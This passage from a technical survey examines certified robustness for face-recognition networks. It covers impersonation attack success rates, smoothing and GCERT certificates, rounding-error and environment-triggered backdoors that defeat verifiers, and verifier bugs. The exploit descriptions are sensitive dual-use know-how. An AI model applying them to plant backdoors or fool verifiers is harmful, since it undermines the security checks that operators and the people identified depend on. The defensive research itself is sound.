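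They tested three widely used networks on a gallery of 100,000 generated people, attacking 5,000 of them. The system counted as fooled if it matched the altered face to somebody else. The ArcFace network chose the right person for 84.9% of the attacked faces, and two versions of another network, FaceNet, did for 76.9% and 71.0%. When the gallery grew from 5,000 people to a million, accuracy under attack on the same 5,000 faces fell from around 85% to around 70%, as the geometry of search would suggest.

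The choice of attack mattered even more. Pérez and colleagues also ran a minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the system. It eventually fooled the ArcFace network on all 5,000 faces, but only three of the changes were within the budget, whereas the first attack had succeeded within the budget on about 755 faces. Using only the minimum-norm attack, they would have measured the network's accuracy under attack as 99.9%.

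To compute certificates, they applied randomized smoothing to the five directions instead of the pixels. They ran the certification on 500 faces, using 10,000 noisy copies of each, and found that certified accuracy within the budget was "remarkably low". They concluded that stronger attacks can fool these networks, but the result does not support this. A failure to certify proves nothing about the robust radius, and the certificates apply to the smoothed system, not the original network.

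The noise is another plausible cause of the low figures. In one setting the researchers tried, the noise in each direction had a standard deviation equal to that direction's budget. To certify the whole perturbation set, the right person would then need about 84% of the votes. But with five directions, about 96% of the noisy copies fall outside the perturbation set, where the researchers judged that the face may no longer look like the same person. Halving the standard deviation still leaves 55% of copies outside and raises the required share of votes to 97.7%. The networks also had no training on such noise.

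*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) also starts from an image generator but uses no noise. Its tool, GCERT, changes one attribute at a time, so the altered faces come from a straight line of generator inputs. If both networks use ReLUs, they bend this line into a chain of straight pieces, which a verifier can follow exactly and far more easily than a region with many dimensions. GCERT then gives lower and upper bounds on the share of the line that keeps the original decision. On the toy network, the decision is A on 83% of the line from (1, 0) to (1, −0.6), since it changes at x₂ = −0.5.

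Yuan and colleagues applied the method to a network that takes two photographs and estimates the probability that they show the same person. They used 100 pairs of 64 × 64 photographs of celebrities and altered one photograph in each pair.

| Change | Variants proved to keep the decision | Upper bound on that share |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the face | 97.6% | 100% |
| Hair colour | 95.0% | 98.1% |
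| Nose size | 90.3% | 95.2% |
| Opening or closing the eyes, or adding glasses | 60.3% | 69.7% |

The last row proves a weakness, because at least 30.3% of the variants change the decision. A stronger verifier could not reverse this result, although it could reverse the failed certificates of Pérez and colleagues. Eyeglasses matter in both studies. For all three networks, the first attack by Pérez and colleagues used more of its budget on eyeglasses than on any other attribute.

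The other rows are weaker than certificates. If 97.6% of the variants keep the decision, an attacker may still be able to choose one of the remaining 2.4%. GCERT also covers only changes that its generator has learned from photographs, and only along one line at a time, so separate proofs for glasses and for turning the head do not combine into a proof for both together.

### How often current attacks succeed

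The strictest published tests of face systems report attack success rates and provide no certificates. Kim and colleagues tested impersonation against Amazon's commercial Rekognition service at a confidence threshold of 99, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement. With at most 100 queries per person, their attack succeeded for 92.8% of the people tested from LFW. On two other collections, which feature side views and large age differences, the rates were 95.24% and 96.87%. Against open-source networks, with thresholds set for a false match rate of one in a million, success rates ranged from 32.63% to 89.27%.

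Strict thresholds had looked much safer against earlier attacks. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, an older attack with the same number of queries beat the one-in-a-million threshold for only about 0.2% of people. A year earlier, *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* had reported success rates from 8.6% to 41.0% against Amazon's service at the same threshold of 99, though on different photographs. A false match rate measures how often strangers match by accident, so it doesn't limit how often an attacker can produce a match on purpose.

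That earlier paper also tested the certified network of Paik and colleagues, which comes from the same university department. The table compares this network with the four networks trained to resist attacks, all on LFW at a false match rate of 0.1%.

| | Certified network | Four attack-trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine pairs accepted | 83.97% | 12.84–51.90% |
| Impersonation by altering a given photograph | 25.53% | 1.60–3.73% |
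| Impersonation with a newly generated face | 75.65–91.18% | 0% |

None of these successes contradicts a certificate. In the second row, the changes that fooled the certified network had an average ℓ₂ size of 6.71, which the paper describes as far beyond the usual limits. However, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of that size spread evenly over a 112 × 112 image is about nine steps out of 255 per value, close to the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The third row involves no original photograph, so there is no distance to compare with a certified radius. The attack-trained networks resisted all the generated faces, but they rejected about half or more of the legitimate users.

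A face system must also handle poor photographs that nobody has tampered with. *OODFace* (2024) tested 19 open networks and three commercial services on ordinary image corruption and changes in appearance, and concluded that these systems remain vulnerable.

### Threats outside the certificate

The angle certificate covers small changes to the pixel values that reach the network, assuming the stored embedding is correct. Many attacks on face systems do not meet these conditions.

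Worn objects change the image far too much for the certificate to cover. Suppose a pair of glasses covers 5% of a 112 × 112 image and changes the values there by 0.3 on average. The ℓ₂ size of the change is then at least 13, compared with a certified radius of 1.0 for the genuine match in the example. GCERT can treat glasses as a perturbation set, but only for glasses like those its generator was trained on.

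A printed photograph or a video replayed on a screen raises a different problem, because it shows the enrolled person. The network computes the right embedding and reports a match, which may even have a large certified radius. Recognising that no live person is in front of the camera is a separate task, usually done by a separate detector with its own weaknesses. An attacker can also replace the camera's signal with video of their choosing, which defeats any safeguard that relies on the camera.

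The same problem affects generated faces. If a fake face has an embedding of length 2 at an angle of 50° to its target, the formula gives the match a certified radius of 2 × sin 20° = 0.68. This certificate correctly proves that small changes to the fake would not stop it from matching the target.

An attacker who can write to the gallery doesn't need to fool the network. Replacing a stored embedding with their own makes every later match with it genuine as far as the network is concerned. A milder attack alters the enrolment photograph slightly before the system stores its embedding. The proof can include this case by adding the two turns together:

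arcsin(ε₁/‖F(x)‖) + arcsin(ε₂/‖F(y)‖) < |τ − θ|

ε₁ and ε₂ are the sizes of the changes to the new photograph x and the enrolment photograph y. If both embeddings have length 2 and the angle is 40°, equal changes to the two photographs must each stay below 2 × sin 15° = 0.52, about half the radius for changing the new photograph alone.

Most systems also find, straighten and crop the face in the camera image before passing it to the embedding network. The certificate applies only to changes made to the cropped image. A small change to the full image could shift the crop by a pixel or two, which can change many of the cropped values and exceed the certified radius.

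### Explaining a match to a human reviewer

When a match has serious consequences, a person often reviews it. An angle of 52° between the embeddings gives the reviewer little basis for judging the match, and a certified radius adds only that a slightly different photograph would have produced the same result. A match explanation shows which parts of the two faces made the embeddings similar.

*Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (2025) cites several methods, published between 2022 and 2024, for finding which parts of an image a match depends on. Some treat the network as a black box, and others trace the similarity score back through its layers to the image. A simple black-box test is to cover one region at a time and measure the angle again. Suppose the threshold is 70° and the original angle is 40°. If covering the mouth raises the angle to 42° and covering the glasses raises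 it to 75°, the match depends on the glasses, and a reviewer has good reason to ask for another photograph.

The Lipschitz certificate immediately provides a sufficient explanation of the match, but not a useful one. In the example with a radius of 1.0, letting every colour value in an 18 × 18 patch vary by up to 8/255 produces a change of size at most 0.98, so the remaining 97% of the pixels are sufficient for the match. The same holds for any patch of that size, whether it covers an eye or a piece of the background, because the certificate uses one limit for all pixels. To find out which pixels matter, a verifier would have to examine the network itself, and verifiers have produced such explanations only for networks that are small compared with modern face networks.

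Explanations are more useful for rejecting a match than for confirming one. A search returns the people in the gallery who look most like the person in the photograph, so a false match will usually resemble that person. An explanation of the false match will highlight real similarities, such as the shape of the eyes or the jaw, and may make a reviewer more confident in a wrong answer. With a gallery of a million people and a false match rate of one in a million, a search for someone who is not in the gallery returns one false match on average.

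A reviewer can guard against this by comparing the explanations for the first and second candidates. If the two candidates are at 40° and 60° and the same regions account for both, the explanations give no reason to prefer the first. The reviewer then needs evidence from outside the system, such as a scar that the network did not use or a record of where the person was.

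## From certificates to security: the argument premise by premise

People want guarantees for face identification because some users want the system to fail. An operator can plan for rare accidental failures, but an attacker who finds one photograph that causes a false match can use it every day. A certificate seems to suit this situation, because it rules out failures however hard someone looks for them. The argument from certificates to security has five premises:

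1. Attackers adapt, so past failed attacks are weak evidence about the next one.
2. A certificate covers every attack in its perturbation set.
3. Real attacks fall inside that set.
4. The certificate is true of the system that runs.
5. The certified decision is the right one.

If all five hold, an attacker cannot make the system decide wrongly at an input that has a certificate.

### Attackers adapt

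In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) describe ordinary defences as best responses to particular attacks, so an attacker needs only one method that the defender did not prepare for. More than thirty published defences have failed under later analysis, which fits this description.

A long record of failed attacks still has some value. Cryptographers trust the cipher AES without a proof that it is secure, because experts have attacked it in public for more than 25 years without a practical break. Some image classifiers have a shorter record of the same kind. When Scionis and colleagues looked for combinations of attacks stronger than AutoAttack, their best one did no better on average under ℓ∞ distance. The premise is therefore sound for new defences but too strong for networks that many groups have attacked for years. Even for those networks, the record covers only small changes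 within a fixed distance.

### A certificate covers every attack in its set

With a sound verifier, this premise is true by definition. The proof does not depend on how the attacker finds the altered input, so it also covers attack methods nobody has invented yet.

Randomized smoothing gives a weaker guarantee if the attacker can retry. A smoothed classifier draws new noise for each query, and with the usual settings each answer has up to a 0.1% chance of being a class other than the true majority. Someone who submits the same altered photograph 1,000 times therefore has up to a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1,000) of getting at least one wrong answer. Errors are most likely when the vote is nearly even, and an attacker at the edge of the certified radius tries to make it so. Reducing the error chance per query to one in a million lowers the 63% to 0.1%, but the classifier will abstain more often.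 Locking an account after a few attempts also limits the risk.

### Attackers need not respect a distance

An attacker who measures changes differently from the certifier may have much more freedom than the certificate suggests. Cullen and colleagues give the conversion. For an input with d values, a certificate of radius r in ℓp distance covers every change whose ℓq size is below

r × min(1, d^(1/q − 1/p))

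For a photograph with 150,528 values, an ℓ₂ certificate of radius 1 covers ℓ∞ changes only up to 1/√150,528 ≈ 0.0026, about two-thirds of one step on a 255-step brightness scale. An ℓ∞ certificate of radius 8/255 covers changing every value by 8/255, but not changing a single value by 9/255.

Many realistic changes are large by any of these measures. Adding 0.2 to the brightness of every value in that photograph moves it an ℓ₂ distance of 78, but a person would still see the same picture. In *TSS*, Li, Weber and colleagues (2021) tested a crude attack, a random brightness change of up to 40%, which reduced one ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%.

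Such changes are large, but they have few parameters, and a certificate can cover the parameters instead of the pixels. For brightness, the smoothed classifier takes a vote over copies of the image, each brightened or darkened by a single random amount drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If an attacker brightens the image by b, every random amount shifts by b. This is ordinary smoothing in one dimension, so the formula of Cohen and colleagues applies, with the radius now measuring brightness. If σ = 0.1 and one class receives at least 97.7% of the votes, the certificate covers every brightness change of up to 0.2. A change of 0.2 is equivalent to an ℓ₂ change of 78, far beyond any pixel certificate. The proof assumes that no value gets cut off at black or white, because that would destroy information and the shifts would no longer add up.

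Li, Weber and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice is the same as applying it once with a different setting. Brightness changes, contrast changes, image shifts and Gaussian blur are all resolvable. The best noise depends on the transformation. Blur can only be added, and exponential noise, which is never negative, gives better certificates for it than Gaussian noise.

Rotation is harder because rotating an image involves averaging neighbouring pixels, so rotating by 10° and then by 20° gives a slightly different picture from rotating by 30° once. To certify all rotations up to 30° either way, the method first rotates the image to many closely spaced angles. It then calculates an upper bound on the ℓ₂ distance from any rotated picture to the nearest sampled one, and checks that ordinary smoothing certifies every sampled picture at a radius at least as large as that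 bound. On ImageNet this gave a certified accuracy of 30.4%.

A vote can also provide a certificate against a worn object or a sticker. Suppose a face system cuts each 112 × 112 image into 112 overlapping horizontal strips, each 10 rows high, that wrap around from the bottom of the image to the top. It identifies the person from each strip separately and returns the name with the most votes. A pair of glasses that covers 20 adjacent rows can touch at most 20 + 10 − 1 = 29 strips. Changing a vote from the leader to the runner-up reduces the lead by 2, so a lead of more than 58 votes, such as 90 to 22, is safe whatever the glasses look like. However, each vote uses less than a tenth of the image, which makes ordinary mistakes more common.

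These certificates only partly answer the objection, because the defender has to specify the transformation in advance. A certificate for rotations of up to 30° does not cover 31°, and one for rotating a flat picture does not cover a person turning their head. As with GCERT, separate certificates for two changes do not combine into one for both, though Li, Weber and colleagues certify some pairs together, such as rotation with brightness. The premise is strongest where the physical or digital setting limits the attacker, for example when a program can alter only a few bytes of a file, and weakest where the attacker stands in front of a camera.

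### Proofs about exact numbers, systems that round

Most verifiers assume exact real numbers, but a deployed network rounds after every operation. A nearby input might therefore change the deployed network's decision even though the exact network's decision is provably stable. Jia and Rinard found such inputs for two verifiers that calculate a network's robustness exactly, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020).

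Lipschitz certificates seemed less exposed to rounding error, because they usually underestimate the robust radius and so leave a margin. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether that margin is enough, using a certifier that calculates in exact fractions and whose code other researchers had formally verified. On three ordinary image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray's search found pairs of inputs that refuted the certificates, but the inputs in each pair were only 0.00000004 to 0.000002 apart. At the standard radii, from 0.141 to 0.3, the search did not refute the certificate of any test image.

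Murray then assumed an attacker who can edit the network's weights. The attack adds a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracts the corresponding amount in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, the addition and subtraction cancel almost perfectly. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so 1,000,000 + 0.03 rounds to 1,000,000, and subtracting a million leaves 0 instead of 0.03. The Lipschitz calculation does not use the added constants, so for the certifier the network is practically the same as before.

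| Data | ℓ₂ radius | Added constant | Certified test images refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.3 | 1 million | 24 (0.25%) |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 3 million | 204 (2.5%) |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.141 | 4 million | 370 (7.9%) |

The tampered MNIST network classified 98.33% of test images correctly and the original 98.40%, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the tampering. The search may have missed other counterexamples. An operator who certifies a network from an untrusted supplier is exposed to this attack.

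Rounding can be included in the proof. If K is the Lipschitz constant of the margin m, Murray's certifier requires

m(x) > K·ε + e₁ + e₂

where e₁ bounds the rounding error at x and e₂ bounds it at every other input in the perturbation set. It certified nothing on the tampered networks, which is the safe answer. On honest networks the cost was small except on CIFAR-10. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, and the last column uses measurements from a 64-bit run of the network to tighten the bounds.

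| Data | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

CIFAR-10 is affected most because its inputs are large compared with the certified radius. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers, and a smaller radius leaves less room for them. In 16-bit arithmetic, the certifier could not certify any input on any network. Murray mechanised the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier itself is an unverified Python program.

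Accounting for rounding is not enough if the order of the calculation can vary. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the environment they are running in. One detector calculates 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216. A 64-bit program gets 1, but a 32-bit program gets 0 because it rounds the first sum back to 16,777,216. If the result is the one the attacker chose, the detector switches on a backdoor that makes the network misclassify. The same network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in one precision and 0.11% in the other.

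Another detector adds 512 small numbers that total 2, then adds and subtracts 16,777,216 or its 64-bit equivalent. The result is 2 if the small numbers are added first, but 0 if the large number is added early, because the small ones are then rounded away. The order depends on the graphics processor and software library, which are designed for speed, and can also depend on how many images run together. Szász and colleagues tried a network with this detector in eight environments. Its accuracy was 98.11% in seven of them and 0.11% in the eighth, which ran one image at a time on a graphics processor with the Flux library. Six of the ten verifier set-ups they tested missed this backdoor, and all ten missed the one that depends on precision.

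Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because the verified function would still differ from the deployed one. The premise holds only if the proof covers a specific number format and order of operations, and the operator keeps both fixed. That is realistic for a door lock with its own chip, but much harder for a cloud service that moves work between machines. Murray reports that α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and NNV all assume exact arithmetic, both in the network and in their own calculations.

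### Trusting the verifier

The verifier is also a program and can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues count incorrect results in the regular track of the 2026 competition as follows.

| Tool | Incorrect results | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 of them in sentence classification |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 in sentence classification, 8 on tasks with hidden counterexamples |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 of them in sentence classification |
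| SuperSimple | 14 | Networks that encode random formulas |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on shifted handwritten digits, 3 on collision avoidance |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators |
| CORA | 1 | Networks that encode random formulas |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | Tasks with hidden counterexamples |

The count combines false proofs with reported vulnerabilities whose counterexamples were missing or invalid. Only the false proofs could lead an operator to believe that a vulnerable decision is safe. Agate's developer traced many of its errors to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The table does not separate the two kinds of error for the other tools, so the count cannot be read as a rate of false proofs.

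The stricter rule for counterexamples described earlier reduces disputes but does not end them, because the organisers still tolerate an error of 0.0001 in the network's output. A tool whose counterexample relies on this tolerance receives full points, and its answer does not count against a tool that claims a proof. Two contradictory answers can therefore both score when an input lies very close to the decision boundary. Which answer is right may depend on the program that runs the network, and the organisers fixed one version of one program as the reference.

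A high score is weak evidence that a tool proves its answers, because an unproved claim that nobody refutes earns as many points as a proof. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, searches for the extremes of the output, and reports "proved" if the extremes it found satisfy the property. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. SobolBox still reported 204 properties as proved, incurred two penalties in all, and earned the maximum score on two benchmarks.

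A verifier could instead hand over evidence that a much simpler program can check. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added this ability to a verifier called Marabou. They used Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities. If a set of inequalities has no solution, one can always multiply some of them by positive numbers and add them up to get an obvious contradiction. Near (1, 0), the toy network's margin is 1 + 2x₂, so a counterexample at ε = 0.4 would have to satisfy

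1 + 2x₂ ≤ 0  and  −0.4 − x₂ ≤ 0

Adding the first inequality to twice the second gives 0.2 ≤ 0, which is false. The multipliers 1 and 2 are the whole proof, and anyone can check them by hand without trusting the program that found them. A branch-and-bound verifier lists multipliers for every case, and the checker also confirms that the cases cover every input.

*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) applies the same idea with exact fractions, so the checker makes no rounding errors. It also proves that a contradiction among inequalities in d unknowns never needs more than d + 1 multipliers, which limits the size of each case, but the number of cases remains the problem. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) note that proofs take a lot of memory and that verifiers must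 switch off some optimisations to produce them. They propose proving the property for a smaller network and separately proving that its outputs cover those of the original.

Another option is to shorten the proofs. The algorithm in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reduced proof size by 37–82% on average and checking time by 30–88%, while adding 7–20% to the verifier's running time.

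A checkable proof removes the need to trust the verifier, but it solves the rounding problem only if its inequalities include rounding errors. The checker also needs the network's weights, which a supplier may want to keep secret. In principle, the supplier could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a calculation gave the stated result without revealing the numbers in it. The supplier would publish a short code that fixes the weights without disclosing them, then prove that the multipliers are valid for those weights. To connect the certificate to the running service, the supplier would also have to prove with each answer that the same weights produced it. Both proofs add a lot of computation for every arithmetic operation they cover.

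### An attacked input can have a certificate

Cullen and colleagues mainly challenge the last premise. Researchers often describe a certified radius as the distance within which no adversarial example exists. That description assumes that the input is genuine and the decision correct, and a deployed system cannot check either. If the input is already adversarial, the nearest different decision may be the correct one.

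The toy network shows how easily an attacker can obtain a certificate. Moving the input from (1, 0) to (1, −0.6) changes the decision from A to B, and the altered input has a robust radius of only 0.1. Moving it further, to (1, −1), gives B a margin of 1. The margin's Lipschitz constant is 2, so decision B has a certified radius of 0.5, the same as the original decision.

The objection is correct but narrower than it first appears. If the system certifies the received input at radius R and the attacker changed the original by less than R, the original lies inside the certified region and gets the same decision. Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate fixes the decision against an attacker limited in this way. In the example, the attacker moved the input by 1, twice the certified radius. So if a certified decision is wrong, either the attacker went beyond the radius and the premise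 about real attacks fails, or the model was already wrong about the genuine input, which is an ordinary error.

Operators of a face system could respond by certifying the inputs whose right answer they know, such as photographs taken at enrolment after checking a passport. Each certificate covers small changes to that photograph, but not a new photograph of the same person, which differs from it by far more than the radius. Certifying a labelled collection of impostors' photographs is more useful, because it shows the share that no small change can turn into a match. But the attacker still chooses which photograph to start from. If each photograph independently has a 95% chance of a certified rejection, an attacker with 50 photographs has a 92% chance of holding at least one without a certificate. The attacker would do best to try that photograph first, though it is not necessarily vulnerable.

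### The missing certificate as an alarm

Cullen and colleagues argue that the absence of a certificate is currently the only reliable and actionable information that certification provides. Adversarial examples tend to have small certified radii because they often lie near a decision boundary, but Cullen and colleagues treat this tendency as a rule of thumb with no theory behind it.

A fixed alarm threshold gives a guarantee. Suppose the system raises an alarm and refuses to decide whenever the certified radius is below R. If two inputs receive different decisions and neither triggers the alarm, the regions of radius R around them cannot overlap, so the inputs are at least 2R apart. More generally, if a genuine input has a certified radius r, an attacker must change it by at least r + R to get a different decision without an alarm.

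For the face example with embeddings of length 2 and a match threshold of 70°, an alarm at R = 0.5 requires the angle to be at least 14.5° from the threshold. The system then accepts matches below 55.5°, rejects people above 84.5°, and sends everyone in between to a human reviewer. The impostor at 85°, with a certified radius of 0.52, now has to change the photograph by at least 1.02 instead of 0.52 to be accepted automatically. The stranger at 72° goes to the reviewer, as will genuine users photographed in poor light, whose angles are often larger. For this kind of certificate, the alarm amounts to a stricter threshold on each side, which operators could set without any proof, but they need the proof to guarantee the minimum change of 1.02.

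### Published radii and the word "guarantee"

Certificates can also help the attacker. Someone who knows that no adversarial example exists within 0.5 of an input can start searching at that distance. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a system that reveals its certificates may be less secure than one without them, and that only people with trusted access to the model should see them.

Keeping radii secret helps against an attacker who can only send queries. But the standard threat model in this literature assumes the attacker has the weights and can therefore calculate the same certificates. A radius is also hard to keep secret when it follows from other outputs. In a Lipschitz-bounded classifier, the radius is the margin divided by a constant, so publishing the class scores reveals it. Withholding radii makes sense and has little downside, but the system's security should not depend on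 it.

Cullen and colleagues worry most about how people understand the word "guarantee". An operator who hears that a model has guaranteed robustness may see no need for other protection, although the proof does not cover rotations, poisoned training data or stolen models. They call this security theatre. They compare it to differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about what published statistics reveal, which organisations can advertise while staying vague about its limits. To the objection that a partial improvement is still an improvement, they reply that false confidence may divert effort from other defences and outweigh the gain.

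That answer depends on how operators behave, which the paper does not measure. Replacing a liveness detector with a certificate leaves a face system worse off, while adding a certificate to the detector does no harm beyond reducing accuracy. The paper also calls for research on how users understand such claims, and for information that gives a radius meaning. An ℓ₂ radius of 2 may contain every other image in a dataset or none at all, and a user cannot tell which from the number alone.

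### What rules require

None of the rules that apply most closely to face systems requires a certificate. The European Union's AI Act lists remote biometric identification as high-risk, but not one-to-one verification used only to confirm a claimed identity. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and, where appropriate, to take measures against inputs designed to make a model err. It does not specify which measures to use, so a provider can rely on attack tests, a certificate or both.

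ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard published in 2023, gives a methodology for people who have decided to seek a formal proof of a neural network's robustness. It does not set a radius that a network must reach. NIST's 2025 report on adversarial machine learning is a taxonomy of attacks and defences. It discusses randomized smoothing, formal verification and adversarial training as defences against altered inputs, and it imposes no requirements.

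The designers of the sentence classification benchmark described in the competition report by Ladner and colleagues cite EU legislation that requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when asked. They argue that developers should go beyond this duty and provide firm and, if possible, formal guarantees of accurate disclosure.

General security frameworks also do not fit well with a one-time proof. Cullen and colleagues note that ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework both call for continuous monitoring and risk assessment. A certificate covers one network in one number format, so it no longer applies once the operator retrains the network or changes the hardware. Cullen and colleagues add that a small organisation might satisfy its auditors by recording its certificates, even if nobody uses them to make decisions.
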